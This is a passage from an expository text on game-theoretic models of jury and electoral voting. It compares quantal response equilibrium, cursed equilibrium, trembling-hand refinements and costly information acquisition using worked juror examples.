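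Both readings give the same vote probabilities, so we can't tell them apart using votes from a single experiment. But clearer instructions or more practice should reduce mistakes without removing a juror's unease. A juror who votes against the evidence by mistake is also worse off for it, whereas one who does so out of unease gets what they prefer, though the jury is wrong just as often. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) points out that in several experiments, including some of McKelvey and Palfrey's, the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. That is easier to explain if at least some of the noise comes from mistakes.

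### Other models of error

Reinhard Selten introduced errors into game theory in 1975 for a different purpose, to choose among Nash equilibria. In his theory, each player may tremble and pick an unintended option. The theorist lets the probability of a tremble shrink to zero and keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive for at least one pattern of trembles. Players make no errors in the resulting prediction, so the theory can't explain behaviour that differs from every Nash equilibrium.

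Suppose five voters choose among candidates A, B and C by plurality, with ties broken by lot, and all five prefer A to B and B to C. Everyone voting for C is a Nash equilibrium, because C still wins four to one if one voter switches. Trembles rule this out, because once others may vote by mistake, a single vote could matter, and a vote for C never helps someone who ranks C last. But trembles do not rule out everyone voting for B, even though all five prefer A. If mistaken votes for C are much more common than mistaken votes for A, the most likely close race is between B and C, and voting for B is the best way to stop C.

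Trembles rule out few winners in plurality elections more generally. *Sophisticated voting and equilibrium refinements under plurality rule* (De Sinopoli, 2000) showed that they can exclude the election of at most one candidate, whatever the voters' preferences. *Miscounts, Duverger's Law and Duverger's Hypothesis* (Messner and Polborn, 2011) puts the errors in the vote count instead. With a small chance of miscounts, exactly two candidates receive votes in equilibrium, but the only candidate who cannot win is one who would lose to every rival one on one.

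Requiring equilibria to survive trembles can also rule out too many of them. Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues (2016), in *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, give an example of a plurality election with no trembling-hand equilibrium. The example must assume that voters do not randomise, since Selten proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomise. They also show that checking whether a given candidate can win in a trembling-hand equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

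A simpler model, noisy Nash, keeps the errors but ignores how much voters lose by making them. Each voter plays the Nash strategy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and chooses at random otherwise, and nobody adjusts to anyone else's errors. In the three-juror example, $\varepsilon = 0.55$ gives the same behaviour as QRE with $\lambda = 10$. If the loss from a wrong verdict becomes ten times as large, jurors in the noisy Nash model still follow their signals 72.5 percent of the time, while jurors in the QRE do so almost always. The models also predict different behaviour when errors change what a pivotal vote implies. As in the earlier unanimous jury whose members flipped one sincere vote in four, a careful juror may have to change their vote because others make errors. Noisy Nash leaves this out, so it is a useful benchmark. If QRE fits no better, its extra assumptions are not justified.

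Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull (2002) offered a third alternative, in which players pay for precision. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, mentions it as another route to the logit formula. Players must make an effort to carry out the choice they want, and they choose the best amount of effort. In a version that yields the logit formula, a voter who gains $\Delta$ from the better option chooses its probability $s$ to maximise

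$$s\Delta-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\ln 2+s\ln s+(1-s)\ln(1-s)\right].$$

The bracket is zero for a coin toss and rises to 0.69 for a certain choice, so $1/\lambda$ is the cost per unit of precision. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\lambda\Delta$, which is the logit formula again. For the jurors with $\lambda = 10$, never making an error would cost 0.069 and gain only 0.048 over a coin toss, while following the signal 72.5 percent of the time costs 0.010 and gains 0.022. The jurors therefore do better by accepting some errors, and anything that lowers the cost of deliberation should reduce those errors. Other cost functions would give other formulas.

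### Whether any data could refute QRE

The main objection to QRE is that it can fit anything if the modeller may choose the noise freely. Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved this for any finite game with simultaneous moves. If players choose every option with positive probability, there are shocks with an average of zero that make their behaviour a QRE. This holds if the modeller requires the shocks to a player's options to be independent or to have the same distribution, and fails only if the modeller requires both.

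In the jury game, a suitable payoff shock can make it a QRE for jurors to vote against their signals most of the time. Suppose they do so 90 percent of the time. Each juror is then right with probability 0.34, the jury is right 27 percent of the time, and a juror would gain about 0.09 by following the signal. Now suppose the payoff from voting against the signal includes a shock worth +0.18 with probability 0.9 and −1.62 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, but it outweighs the gain from following the signal nine times in ten, so jurors vote against their signals 90 percent of the time, as assumed.

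Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless something limits the noise, though they say this is no criticism of QRE as an idea. An early version of their paper prompted Goeree and colleagues to develop regular QRE, which places conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every option must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must vary smoothly with payoffs. Raising the payoff of one option, with the rest unchanged, must make players choose it more often. Finally, players must choose a better option more often than a worse one, which rules out the perverse jury.

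These conditions can make strong predictions without any particular formula. In one matching game, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins 1 from Column if they play Up and Left or Down and Right, and otherwise Column wins 1 from Row, except that Row's prize for Up and Left is 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time, because Row's choices must leave Column indifferent, and Column plays Left one time in six. Regular QRE requires Row to play Up more than half the time and Column to play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only 16.7 percent of all possible combinations of these probabilities meet both requirements. Regular QRE also implies that Row plays Up more often as the prize for Up and Left rises, whereas Nash equilibrium implies no change. Experiments with similar games have found this increase.

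The requirement that better options be chosen more often is harder to take for granted when there are three options, as when voters may abstain. Goeree and colleagues consider options worth 1, 2 and 3, with normal shocks whose variance is 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. Players then choose the worst option much more often than the middle one. Goeree and colleagues put the worst option's share at about half, but a normal shock with that variance gives about a quarter. They know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this, but private reasons for voting could plausibly vary more than private reasons for staying at home.

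In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the objection irrelevant because applied work almost always assumes independent and identically distributed shocks. They are right about the practice, but Haile and colleagues had already accepted that this assumption restricts behaviour, and argue that how much it does so depends on the game. In the three-juror example it restricts behaviour very little, since some value of $\lambda$ fits any rate of signal-following between 50 and 100 percent. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* describes symmetry conditions that give narrower predictions than regular QRE but broader ones than the logit formula.

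A real test needs a second treatment with the same noise. If jurors follow their signals 72.5 percent of the time when the loss from a wrong verdict is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 10, and doubling the loss should raise the rate to 86 percent. Haile and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need the logit formula. The experimenter computes each option's expected payoff from how the other players behaved. If there are two options and the noise is the same in both treatments, the model predicts that players will choose an option more often when its advantage over the other grows.

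The evidence that $\lambda$ stays the same is mixed. Monica Capra and colleagues (1999) found that a single distribution of noise could explain how claims in the traveler's dilemma change with the payoffs. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) formally tested a fixed distribution in auctions and rejected it, and Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games. Susan Laury and Holt (2002) raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred and found that choices were no less variable, contrary to the logit formula. A rule in which errors depend on the ratio of payoffs fit their data better. If jurors behave that way, the predicted rise to 86 percent may not appear. A value of $\lambda$ from one game is therefore a weak basis for a numerical forecast in another, though QRE predicts the direction of effects more reliably.

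### Voters who differ in precision

Part of this instability could come from estimating one $\lambda$ for a whole pool of subjects, as most studies do. Golman shows that if subjects differ in precision, the single estimate is lower than their average precision, so the group looks less rational than its members are on average.

Suppose that half of all jurors have $\lambda = 5$ and half have $\lambda = 45$, for an average of 25. Juries of three are drawn at random, and everyone knows the mixture. If a wrong verdict carries a loss of 0.5, the less precise jurors follow their signals 62 percent of the time and the more precise 99 percent, or 80 percent overall. An analyst who assumes that all jurors are alike would need $\lambda = 14.8$ to produce that rate. This is below the average of 25 because precision has diminishing returns. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 25 improves a juror's choices much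 more than raising it from 25 to 45, since a juror at 25 already follows the signal nearly every time. The less precise jurors therefore lower the overall rate by more than the more precise jurors raise it.

Golman proves the result for games with two options and any noise with a single peak, which includes the logit case, and his simulations support it with more options. The bias disappears as the payoff gap shrinks towards zero and grows with the gap. In the limit of large gaps, the estimate can't exceed the geometric mean of the true values and may fall as low as the smallest. The same mixture of jurors gives very different estimates at different stakes:

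| Cost of a wrong verdict | Jurors following their signals | Single λ that fits | True average λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 24.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 14.8 | 25 |
| 5 | 99% | 5.8 | 25 |

Each juror's precision stays the same across the rows, but an analyst who assumed identical jurors would conclude that $\lambda$ is unstable and that people become less careful when more is at stake. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that one shared value of $\lambda$ could not fit matching games of the kind described above. Brian Rogers and colleagues found in 2009 that letting $\lambda$ vary between people improved the fit to data pooled across games.

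## The view that voters misread what other votes reveal

Jurors in a quantal response equilibrium know what a pivotal vote implies and sometimes cast the wrong vote anyway. Some economists think the more important mistake happens earlier, when people fail to consider what the other votes reveal and so become confident in the wrong answer. These mistakes tend to go in the same direction, and higher stakes alone won't correct them.

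Much of the evidence comes from auctions. Avery and Kagel (1997) had pairs of people bid for an object. Each bidder privately learned a number between 1 and 4, the object was worth the sum of the two numbers, and the higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In the exact equilibrium, people bid twice their own number, because a rival who bids the same amount must hold the same number. Bidders who ignore this link would add 2.5, the average number, to their own. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, fitted a line to the bids and found that inexperienced subjects bid about 2.95 plus their own number, while experienced subjects bid about 2.02 plus 1.31 times theirs. Experienced subjects were closer to equilibrium, but both groups bid more than the equilibrium amount with low numbers and less with high ones.

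Eyster and Rabin argue that random errors would produce bids both above and below the best bid at every number. They concede that a habit of bidding near the middle of the range would also fit this experiment. But that habit wouldn't explain why people in other auctions overbid whether their private estimate is high or low.

### Cursed equilibrium

In a cursed equilibrium, players correctly predict how often others take each action but underrate how far those actions depend on private information. Let $f(a\mid t)$ be the probability that the other players take actions $a$ when the facts hidden from you, including their signals and the truth about the defendant, are $t$. Let $\bar f(a\mid s)$ be the average of this probability over everything $t$ could be, given your own signal $s$. You then act as if the probability were

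$$\hat f(a\mid t)=\chi\,\bar f(a\mid s)+(1-\chi)\,f(a\mid t).$$

The number $\chi$ runs from 0, which gives exact equilibrium, to 1, where players are fully cursed and see no link between what others know and how those others vote. Averaging $\hat f$ over $t$ gives $\bar f$ whatever $\chi$ is, so players are never wrong about how often others convict. A cursed equilibrium exists in every finite game, because it is a Nash equilibrium of an altered game that partly replaces each player's payoff with its average over what the others might know.

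For a juror, the definition has a simple consequence. The probability of guilt that the juror acts on, given the other votes, is a weighted average of two numbers:

$$(1-\chi)\times\Pr(\text{guilty}\mid\text{own signal and the votes})+\chi\times\Pr(\text{guilty}\mid\text{own signal}).$$

This mistake matters only if other people know something relevant to your own payoff. In the turnout game, supporters already know which side they want, so cursed and exact equilibrium coincide. They also coincide in the simple jury under majority rule, where an even split among the other jurors carries no information. If every juror votes to acquit regardless of signal, the votes are unrelated to the evidence, so there is no relationship for jurors to neglect and this bad equilibrium survives at every $\chi$.

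A little neglect can restore sincere voting. In the earlier three-juror example, signals are right 90 percent of the time when the defendant is guilty and 60 percent when the defendant is innocent. For a juror with a guilty signal, the probability of guilt is 69 percent on the signal alone but only 46 percent when her vote is pivotal, so she should acquit. If $\chi$ is above 0.18, the weighted average of these two probabilities exceeds one half, and sincere voting by everyone is a cursed equilibrium.

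### Six cursed jurors

Suppose that in the unanimous jury of six, signals are right with probability $p = 0.7$ and the two errors are equally bad. If the other five jurors vote sincerely and all vote to convict, a juror with an innocent signal should put the probability of guilt at 97 percent. The signal alone implies 30 percent. A juror who puts weight $\chi$ on the second number and $1 - \chi$ on the first prefers to convict if $\chi$ is below 0.70. In that case the jurors can't all vote sincerely in equilibrium, and those with innocent signals must vote to convict just often enough to leave one another indifferent.

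The calculation follows the exact case. As before, $\rho$ is the ratio of the rates at which a juror votes to convict the guilty and the innocent. The correct odds of guilt, given an innocent signal and $n-1$ votes to convict, are $\rho^{n-1}(1-p)/p$. Setting the weighted average equal to one half and solving gives

$$\rho=\left[\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-2\chi(1-p)}{1-2\chi p}\right]^{1/(n-1)},\qquad \sigma=\frac{p-(1-p)\rho}{p\rho-(1-p)}.$$

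The formula for $\sigma$, the chance of voting to convict on an innocent signal, is the same as in the exact case. If the formula gives a negative value, or if $2\chi p$ is at least 1, $\sigma$ is zero and the jurors vote sincerely. With $\chi = 0.5$, the bracket is 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, so $\rho = 1.403$ and $\sigma = 0.279/0.682 = 0.41$.

| χ | Correct probability of guilt at which the juror is indifferent | σ | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
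|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 to 1 | – | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.88 |

Jurors who neglect more of the evidence in the other votes convict fewer innocent defendants, but they acquit so many more guilty ones that the jury is wrong more often.

Partial neglect also limits how certain a juror can become. With $\chi = 0.5$, a juror with an innocent signal never puts the probability of guilt above 65 percent, however many others vote to convict. If jurors want to be 90 percent sure before convicting, a $\chi$ of 0.15 is enough that everyone with an innocent signal votes to acquit, whatever the size of the jury.

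An experiment could distinguish these predictions from those of QRE. If the loss from a wrong verdict rises tenfold, cursed jurors vote exactly as before, while jurors in a logit QRE make fewer errors. When all six jurors vote sincerely, a juror with an innocent signal could raise the chance of a correct verdict by about five percentage points by voting to convict. Fully cursed jurors with that signal always vote to acquit, whereas players in a regular QRE choose the worse of two options less than half the time. The two kinds of error can occur together. Eyster and Rabin regard the theories as complementary, and their estimates include random noise around the cursed choice.

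### Learning from averages and from past results

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005) starts from a similar idea. Players sort the situations in which others act into classes, know the average behaviour in each class, and expect that average in every situation within it. A juror who puts all other jurors in one class, whatever their signals, knows how often they vote to convict but does not realise that the rate depends on the evidence. Eyster and Rabin note that fully cursed equilibrium is a special case of the version that Jehiel and Frédéric Koessler developed for games with private information.

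A higher $\chi$ makes a juror underestimate every link between votes and evidence to the same degree. In Jehiel's theory, a juror could understand perfectly how the experts on the jury respond to evidence and miss the link entirely for everyone else. This makes his theory more flexible, but the modeller has to choose the classes.

In Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's 2017 model of elections, voters learn only from the outcomes they observe. They judge each option by how well it did when it won, and don't correct for never seeing how the losing option would have done. The model builds on Esponda's behavioural equilibrium (2008) for markets in which one side knows more than the other. The voters need no theory of how other people vote, but the outcomes they see are a biased sample.

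The bias appears in a committee of three that passes reforms by majority vote. Suppose that half of all reforms are good, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and the committee learns whether a reform was good only if it passes. Two members vote sincerely. When the third gets a bad signal, their vote matters only if the others split, and then just 30 percent of reforms are good. But if the third member votes no on bad signals, the reforms that pass anyway are those both colleagues supported, and 70 percent of these turn out to be good, which looks like a reason to vote yes. If the member switches to yes, reforms also pass when only one colleague supports them, and the success rate among reforms passed despite the member's bad signal drops to 43 percent, which looks like a reason to switch back.

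Unlike cursed voters, who infer too little from the other votes, this member infers too much, because the record includes cases in which the member's own vote made no difference. Under unanimity the problem disappears for anyone who sometimes votes yes, because their vote is pivotal whenever a reform passes.

Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium (2016) covers a wider range of mistakes. Players consider a limited set of explanations, possibly all false, and settle on whichever best fits the data their own behaviour generates.

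### Letting the data choose the model

In Jehiel's theory, the modeller decides which situations a player lumps together. In Spiegler and Waizmann's *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026), the grouping depends on limited data. A machine-learning program chooses a model for the player that predicts what the player needs to know from the player's own signal. For each possible signal, the program has the true average outcome plus random noise. It can keep a separate estimate for each signal or pool several signals into one estimate. Pooling averages out some of the noise but hides real differences between the signals.

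The program chooses the model with the smallest average squared error on fresh data, and the player makes the best choice given its prediction. The data come from the players' behavior, which depends on the programs' predictions, so behavior and predictions must be consistent in equilibrium. With two equally likely signals, the program pools them if the noise in the two estimates differs by more than the true averages do. As the noise shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches an analogy-based one with the finest distinctions the program may draw. If those distinctions separate every signal, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

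Spiegler and Waizmann apply this to two voters who must both approve a reform. A good reform is worth 1 to each voter and a bad one −5/8, and the two are equally likely. Signals are right two thirds of the time. In the exact equilibrium that uses the voters' information, voters with good signals always vote yes and voters with bad signals vote yes half the time. The program predicts the average payoff from voting yes, and the noise in each estimate is +0.22 or −0.22 with equal probability.

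In equilibrium, the true averages are 0.424 after a good signal and −0.016 after a bad one. Voters with good signals still always vote yes. There are four equally likely combinations of noise for a voter with a bad signal:

- In two of them, the noise in the bad-signal estimate is positive, and the voter votes yes.
- In the third, both noise terms are negative. The program keeps the signals separate, and the voter votes no.
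- In the fourth, the noise is positive for good signals and negative for bad ones. Pooled and separate estimates then predict equally well, and the program pools 37 percent of the time. The pooled estimate is 0.204, so the voter votes yes when it pools and no otherwise.

The total is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.59, versus 0.50 if the program had to keep the signals separate. The total is higher because pooling mixes the good-signal record into the bad-signal estimate, which makes the reform look better. The same calculation gives 0.50 for noise below about 0.21 and 0.75 for noise between about 0.24 and 0.44. These exact rates depend on the noise taking only two values, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

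Cursed voters rely too much on their own signal, while voters with a pooled estimate ignore it. Fully cursed voters with a bad signal would always vote no here, so coarse beliefs can push votes in either direction. The noise also removes the equilibrium in which both voters always vote no. If the other voter never approved anything, the true average would be zero, and any positive noise would produce a yes vote.

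### How much freedom χ gives

Eyster and Rabin estimate $\chi$ from data rather than deriving it, and the estimates vary. In the two-number auction, the best fit was 1.48 for inexperienced subjects, which is outside the permitted range, and 0.63 for experienced ones. In auctions that Kagel and Dan Levin ran in 1986, the estimates were mostly between 0.4 and 0.9 with four or more bidders but well above 1 with three.

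Eyster and Rabin point out that they don't need a different $\chi$ for each experiment to improve on exact equilibrium. Any value between 0 and 0.6 fits better than zero in every data set they analysed, except some of the jury data. This is more impressive than a good fit at the best value, because an extra parameter always makes a good fit easier. $\chi$ also has no units, so an estimate from one game can be applied directly to another, whereas $\lambda$ depends on the units in which payoffs are measured.

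Data can also contradict the theory. In a unanimous jury of three, $\sigma$ is 0.31 at $\chi = 0$ and falls to zero at $\chi = 0.5$, so no permitted $\chi$ can explain a rate above 0.31. The swing voter experiments are hard to reconcile with full cursedness, because fully cursed students with no information would always have voted for jar A when it was more likely to be right, and most did not.

Average behaviour may also not show how many people are cursed. Suppose a fifth of jurors are fully cursed and the rest are fully rational and know this. In a unanimous jury of six, the rational jurors with innocent signals would vote to convict 81 percent of the time instead of 65, so the overall rate would still be 65 percent. The rational jurors can compensate until about 35 percent of jurors are cursed. If half were cursed, all the rational jurors would vote to convict and the overall rate would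 be 50 percent, compared with 41 percent if every juror had $\chi = 0.5$. An experimenter would need each person's votes over many rounds to tell these cases apart.

### Why experience might not correct the mistake

Another objection is that the view assumes voters forecast others' votes accurately but draw bad inferences from them. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) ask why people with enough experience to know how others behave don't notice their own mistakes when those mistakes lower their payoffs. Laboratory evidence strengthens the objection, since cursedness usually declines with experience.

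Eyster and Rabin answer that people may see what others do without learning how things turned out. For example, new bidders can study past bids without learning what the objects were worth. This explanation fits juries well, because jurors may know how often juries convict but seldom find out whether the defendant was guilty. However, as Eyster and Rabin acknowledge, it supports full cursedness better than any particular intermediate value of $\chi$.

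Cohen and Li instead drop the assumption that players forecast correctly. They start with every possible action and remove those that a cursed player would not choose under any expectation about what others will do. They then repeat this, limiting expectations to the actions that remain. A cautious version also removes at the start any actions that make sense only if the player completely rules out some of the others' choices.

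The cautious version makes a definite prediction for fully cursed jurors ($\chi = 1$). Jurors who see no link between votes and evidence, and think there is some chance of being pivotal, always expect to do better by following their signal, and they don't need to know how often the others convict. Their sincere voting therefore doesn't depend on equilibrium, so the theory can apply to a jury that meets only once.

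Cohen and Li also treat cursedness as a failure of inference rather than a false belief about other people. They cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which subjects bid against computers that copied the subjects' own earlier behaviour. The results were evidence against the idea that cursed players literally believe others ignore their information.

### Votes cast in sequence

The original definition treats every game as if the players chose complete plans at the start. It therefore makes the same prediction whether jurors vote simultaneously or one after another, even though people may find it much easier to learn from votes they have seen than from votes they have to imagine. Eyster and Rabin raised this problem themselves, and experiments by Esponda and Emanuel Vespa confirm that it matters. The definition's predictions also depend on how a modeller writes the game down. If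 the modeller treats the random draw of evidence as a move by an extra player who doesn't care about the outcome, the predicted neglect disappears, although nothing has changed for the jurors.

Two later theories extend cursed equilibrium to games with several moves. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) assumes that people draw correct conclusions from what they have seen but neglect the information in events they only imagine. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) assumes that people also learn too little from what they see. After each move, a player's new belief is $\chi$ times the old one plus $1-\chi$ times the belief that correct updating would give.

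Consider the last of six jurors under unanimity, who has an innocent signal and has watched five others vote to convict one by one. If those five followed their signals, the theories imply these probabilities of guilt in the juror's mind:

| χ | Original cursed equilibrium | Fong and colleagues | Cohen and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

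In Fong and colleagues' theory, the juror's belief depends on how the votes arrive. If the juror saw all five votes at once, the belief at $\chi = 0.5$ would be 0.63, although the evidence is identical. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) gives an example in which people only partly believe a fully reliable announcement. Hearing it again makes them believe it more, though the repetition adds no evidence.

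The slow updating also helps explain how committees vote on a two-stage agenda. When members know only their own preferences, the original theory predicts the same votes as exact equilibrium. Fong and colleagues find that cursed members would vote less strategically, because they learn too little about one another from the first vote. This agrees with experiments in which inexperienced voters mostly voted sincerely.

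In Cohen and Li's version, an early voter can make a different mistake, assuming that later voters will act the same way whatever they see and so overlooking how an early vote influences them. Another limitation, which Cohen and Li acknowledge, is that their players don't carry lessons from one decision to a similar one. A player who discovers after a vote that the other ballots contained useful evidence would neglect such evidence again in the next secret vote. Experiments could test how far real people do the same.

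## The view that voters save on information and thought

Cursed voters would choose better if they thought harder, but the improvement may not be worth the effort. Following the news, studying the evidence and working out what a tie implies all take effort. Many economists therefore still assume that voters optimise but include this effort in the payoffs, so that making mistakes or staying ignorant can be a sensible choice.

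Downs gave this view its best-known form in 1957. One vote almost never decides a large election, so a citizen gains almost nothing by learning enough to vote well, and prefers to let others do the learning. Economists call this rational ignorance. Downs concluded that the election result does not reflect what citizens would want if they were well informed. He did not separate the claim that each voter learns very little from the claim that the election therefore does no better than a coin toss. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003, final version 2006) shows that an election can do better than a coin toss even when each voter learns very little.

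### How an ignorant electorate can choose well

Suppose $N$ voters choose between two options by majority. Each option is equally likely to be the better one, and every voter gains $r$ if the better one wins. Before voting, each voter can buy a signal that is right with probability $1/2 + x$, at a cost of $x^a$. The exponent $a$ determines how much a little information costs. Raising accuracy from 50 to 51 percent costs 0.001 if $a$ is 1.5, but only 0.000001 if $a$ is 3.

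Better information helps a voter only if the others tie. If each of the others is right with probability $1/2+x$, the chance of a tie is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}\,e^{-2Nx^2}$. As in the turnout game, a tie becomes rarer as the electorate grows, and rarer still when the others are well informed. Voters buy information until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost:

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}\;e^{-2Nx^2}=a\,x^{a-1}.$$

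The better option leads by $2Nx$ votes on average, and the standard deviation of its lead is about $\sqrt N$. The electorate is therefore right with probability $\Phi(k)$, where $k = 2x\sqrt N$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Substituting $x = k/(2\sqrt N)$ into the voters' condition, and writing $\varphi$ for the normal density, gives

$$\frac{k^{a-1}}{\varphi(k)}=\frac{2^a r}{a}\,N^{(a-2)/2}.$$

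The left side rises from zero without limit as $k$ rises, so the exponent on $N$ determines how accuracy changes as the electorate grows. If $a$ is above 2, the right side and $k$ both grow with $N$, and the probability of a correct result tends to one. If $a$ is below 2, the right side shrinks to zero and the probability tends to one half. If $a$ equals 2, $N$ drops out and the probability settles between one half and one. With $r = 1$, $k$ is then 0.647 and the electorate is right 74 percent of the time. Pooling votes makes a correct result nearly certain in a large electorate only if each voter's edge $x$ shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of $N$. The table shows the percentage of the time that one voter is right, then the same figure for the whole electorate, with $r = 1$.

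| Cost exponent a | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50.3 / 52 | 50.03 / 51 | 50.00 / 50 |
| 2 | 53.2 / 74 | 51.0 / 74 | 50.03 / 74 |
| 3 | 58.2 / 95 | 53.2 / 98 | 50.15 / 99.9 |

Martinelli's conditions cover any convex cost function $C(x)$. Accuracy tends to one if $C'(0)$ and $C''(0)$ are both zero, to a value between one half and one if $C'(0)$ is zero and $C''(0)$ is positive and finite, and to one half otherwise. For $x^a$ with $a$ above 1, $C'(0)$ is zero, and $C''(0)$ is zero if $a$ is above 2, 2 if $a$ equals 2, and infinite if $a$ is below 2, which agrees with the derivation. If $a$ is 1, the marginal cost of information is positive even for a voter who has none, and no voter acquires any once the electorate is large enough.

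Martinelli also lets some voters be partisans, split evenly between the options. This leaves the conditions unchanged but lowers accuracy in the middle case, from 74 percent to 65 percent if half the electorate is partisan.

### What the optimistic result needs

Voters in these equilibria buy extremely little information. In the electorate of a million with $a = 3$, if the better option is worth \$10,000 to each voter and the cost of information is scaled up to match, each voter would spend about 0.004 cents on information. Martinelli accepts that voters who treat their influence as zero would buy nothing, and that the election would suffer badly. He adds that people may just as easily overrate their influence and learn too much.

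Many kinds of learning also require a minimum amount of money or time. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, point out that a reader pays for a newspaper even if they throw it away unread, and that a juror has to sit through the trial whether or not they listen. With such a fixed cost, accuracy no longer tends to one. Martinelli's answer is that people pick up political information in everyday life and need only give it a little attention. That is much more plausible for a presidential election than for the election of a county judge.

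The model also predicts a close race if voters acquire information, because otherwise their votes would be too unlikely to matter. Martinelli proves that the winning margin, as a share of the vote, shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. In the example with a million voters, the better option wins with about 50.15 percent. Unequal numbers of partisans on the two sides don't change this, because some uninformed voters then vote against the larger partisan group. Real elections with many voters often have wide margins, so the model cannot be a full account of large elections.

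Voters may also fail to reach the good equilibrium. The main version of Martinelli's model assumes that nobody favours either option before learning anything. Heese drops this assumption in *On Political Information and Culture* and finds a second equilibrium, in which voters learn little and the initial favourite almost always wins, even when it is the worse option. This equilibrium exists for every cost function that makes an accurate election possible.

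The reason is that one voter's learning can encourage another's. If A is the favourite, some voters stay ignorant and vote for A. When B is in fact better, informed votes for B offset those votes and make the race closer, giving everyone else more reason to learn. If few people learn, A wins comfortably and learning is pointless. Heese suggests that this may explain why campaigns to inform voters have had limited effects, since they make information easier to get without changing what people expect of one another.

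Differences in skill can also undo the result. In Triossi's *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?* (2009), some voters process information more easily than others. In a large electorate only the most skilled learn anything, and in his basic model the election again approaches a coin toss. Accuracy recovers only if learning takes less effort both for small amounts of information and for the most skilled voters.

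### Why committees stop being useful as they grow

In a committee, the chance of being pivotal is large enough to make careful study worthwhile, but members can still rely on one another's work. Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time, both errors are equally bad, and the group makes the best use of the signals its members gather. A third signal raises the group's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, a fifth by 5.3, a seventh by 3.7 and a ninth by 2.7. Even-numbered signals add nothing, since they can only confirm the group's view or create a tie.

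In *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) prove that, when the committee makes the best use of the evidence, all $n$ members will buy a signal if and only if the last signal is worth at least its cost to a single member. If a signal costs 3 percent of the loss from a wrong decision, all members of a committee of seven will buy one, but not all members of a committee of nine. Yet the eighth and ninth signals would together cost 6 percent of that loss and be worth 2.7 percent to each of the nine members, or 24 percent in total. Committees usually gather too little information because each member bears the full cost of a signal but receives only a share of the benefit.

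Adding members beyond the seventh therefore brings no more evidence. It may bring less, since members who can't agree on who should do the work may each study only some of the time. In 2003, Kaushik Mukhopadhaya gave numerical examples in which this makes a large committee do worse than a small one. Koriyama and Szentes find that the damage is usually slight. In their model, any committee larger than the best size does better, even in its worst equilibrium, than a committee two members smaller than the best size. Their proof requires the value of extra signals to fall quickly and smoothly. Normally distributed signals can meet this condition, but the binary signals in most jury models never do, because the even-numbered ones are worthless.

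The voting rule also matters, because it determines how often a member's vote decides the outcome. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, shows that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. Suppose that all six members of a jury must agree to convict and that the defendant is guilty. If signals are right 60 percent of the time, a juror has little reason to pay attention, because the other five all receive guilty signals only 8 percent of the time. If signals are right 95 percent of the time, the other five all receive guilty signals 77 percent of the time.

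Gerardi and Yariv allow any rule for turning reports into a decision, and find that the best one may go against the reported evidence. The designer can sometimes convict when the guilty reports fall one short of what the evidence requires. This discourages members from reporting "guilty" without studying the case, because such a report is then more likely to do harm. The group errs slightly more often with the evidence it has, but an extra member finds it worthwhile to study the case. This is not always worth doing, and in one of their examples, where signals are right 85 percent of the time, the best committee has three members and follows the evidence, however many people are available.

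Their earlier paper, *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is* (2002), adds that the best group may be smaller than the largest one whose members would all study the question. Koriyama and Szentes doubt that such rules are practical, because a committee that wants the right answer would have to ignore evidence it had already collected. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) instead propose paying people for predicting the vote.

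### Experiments with information for sale

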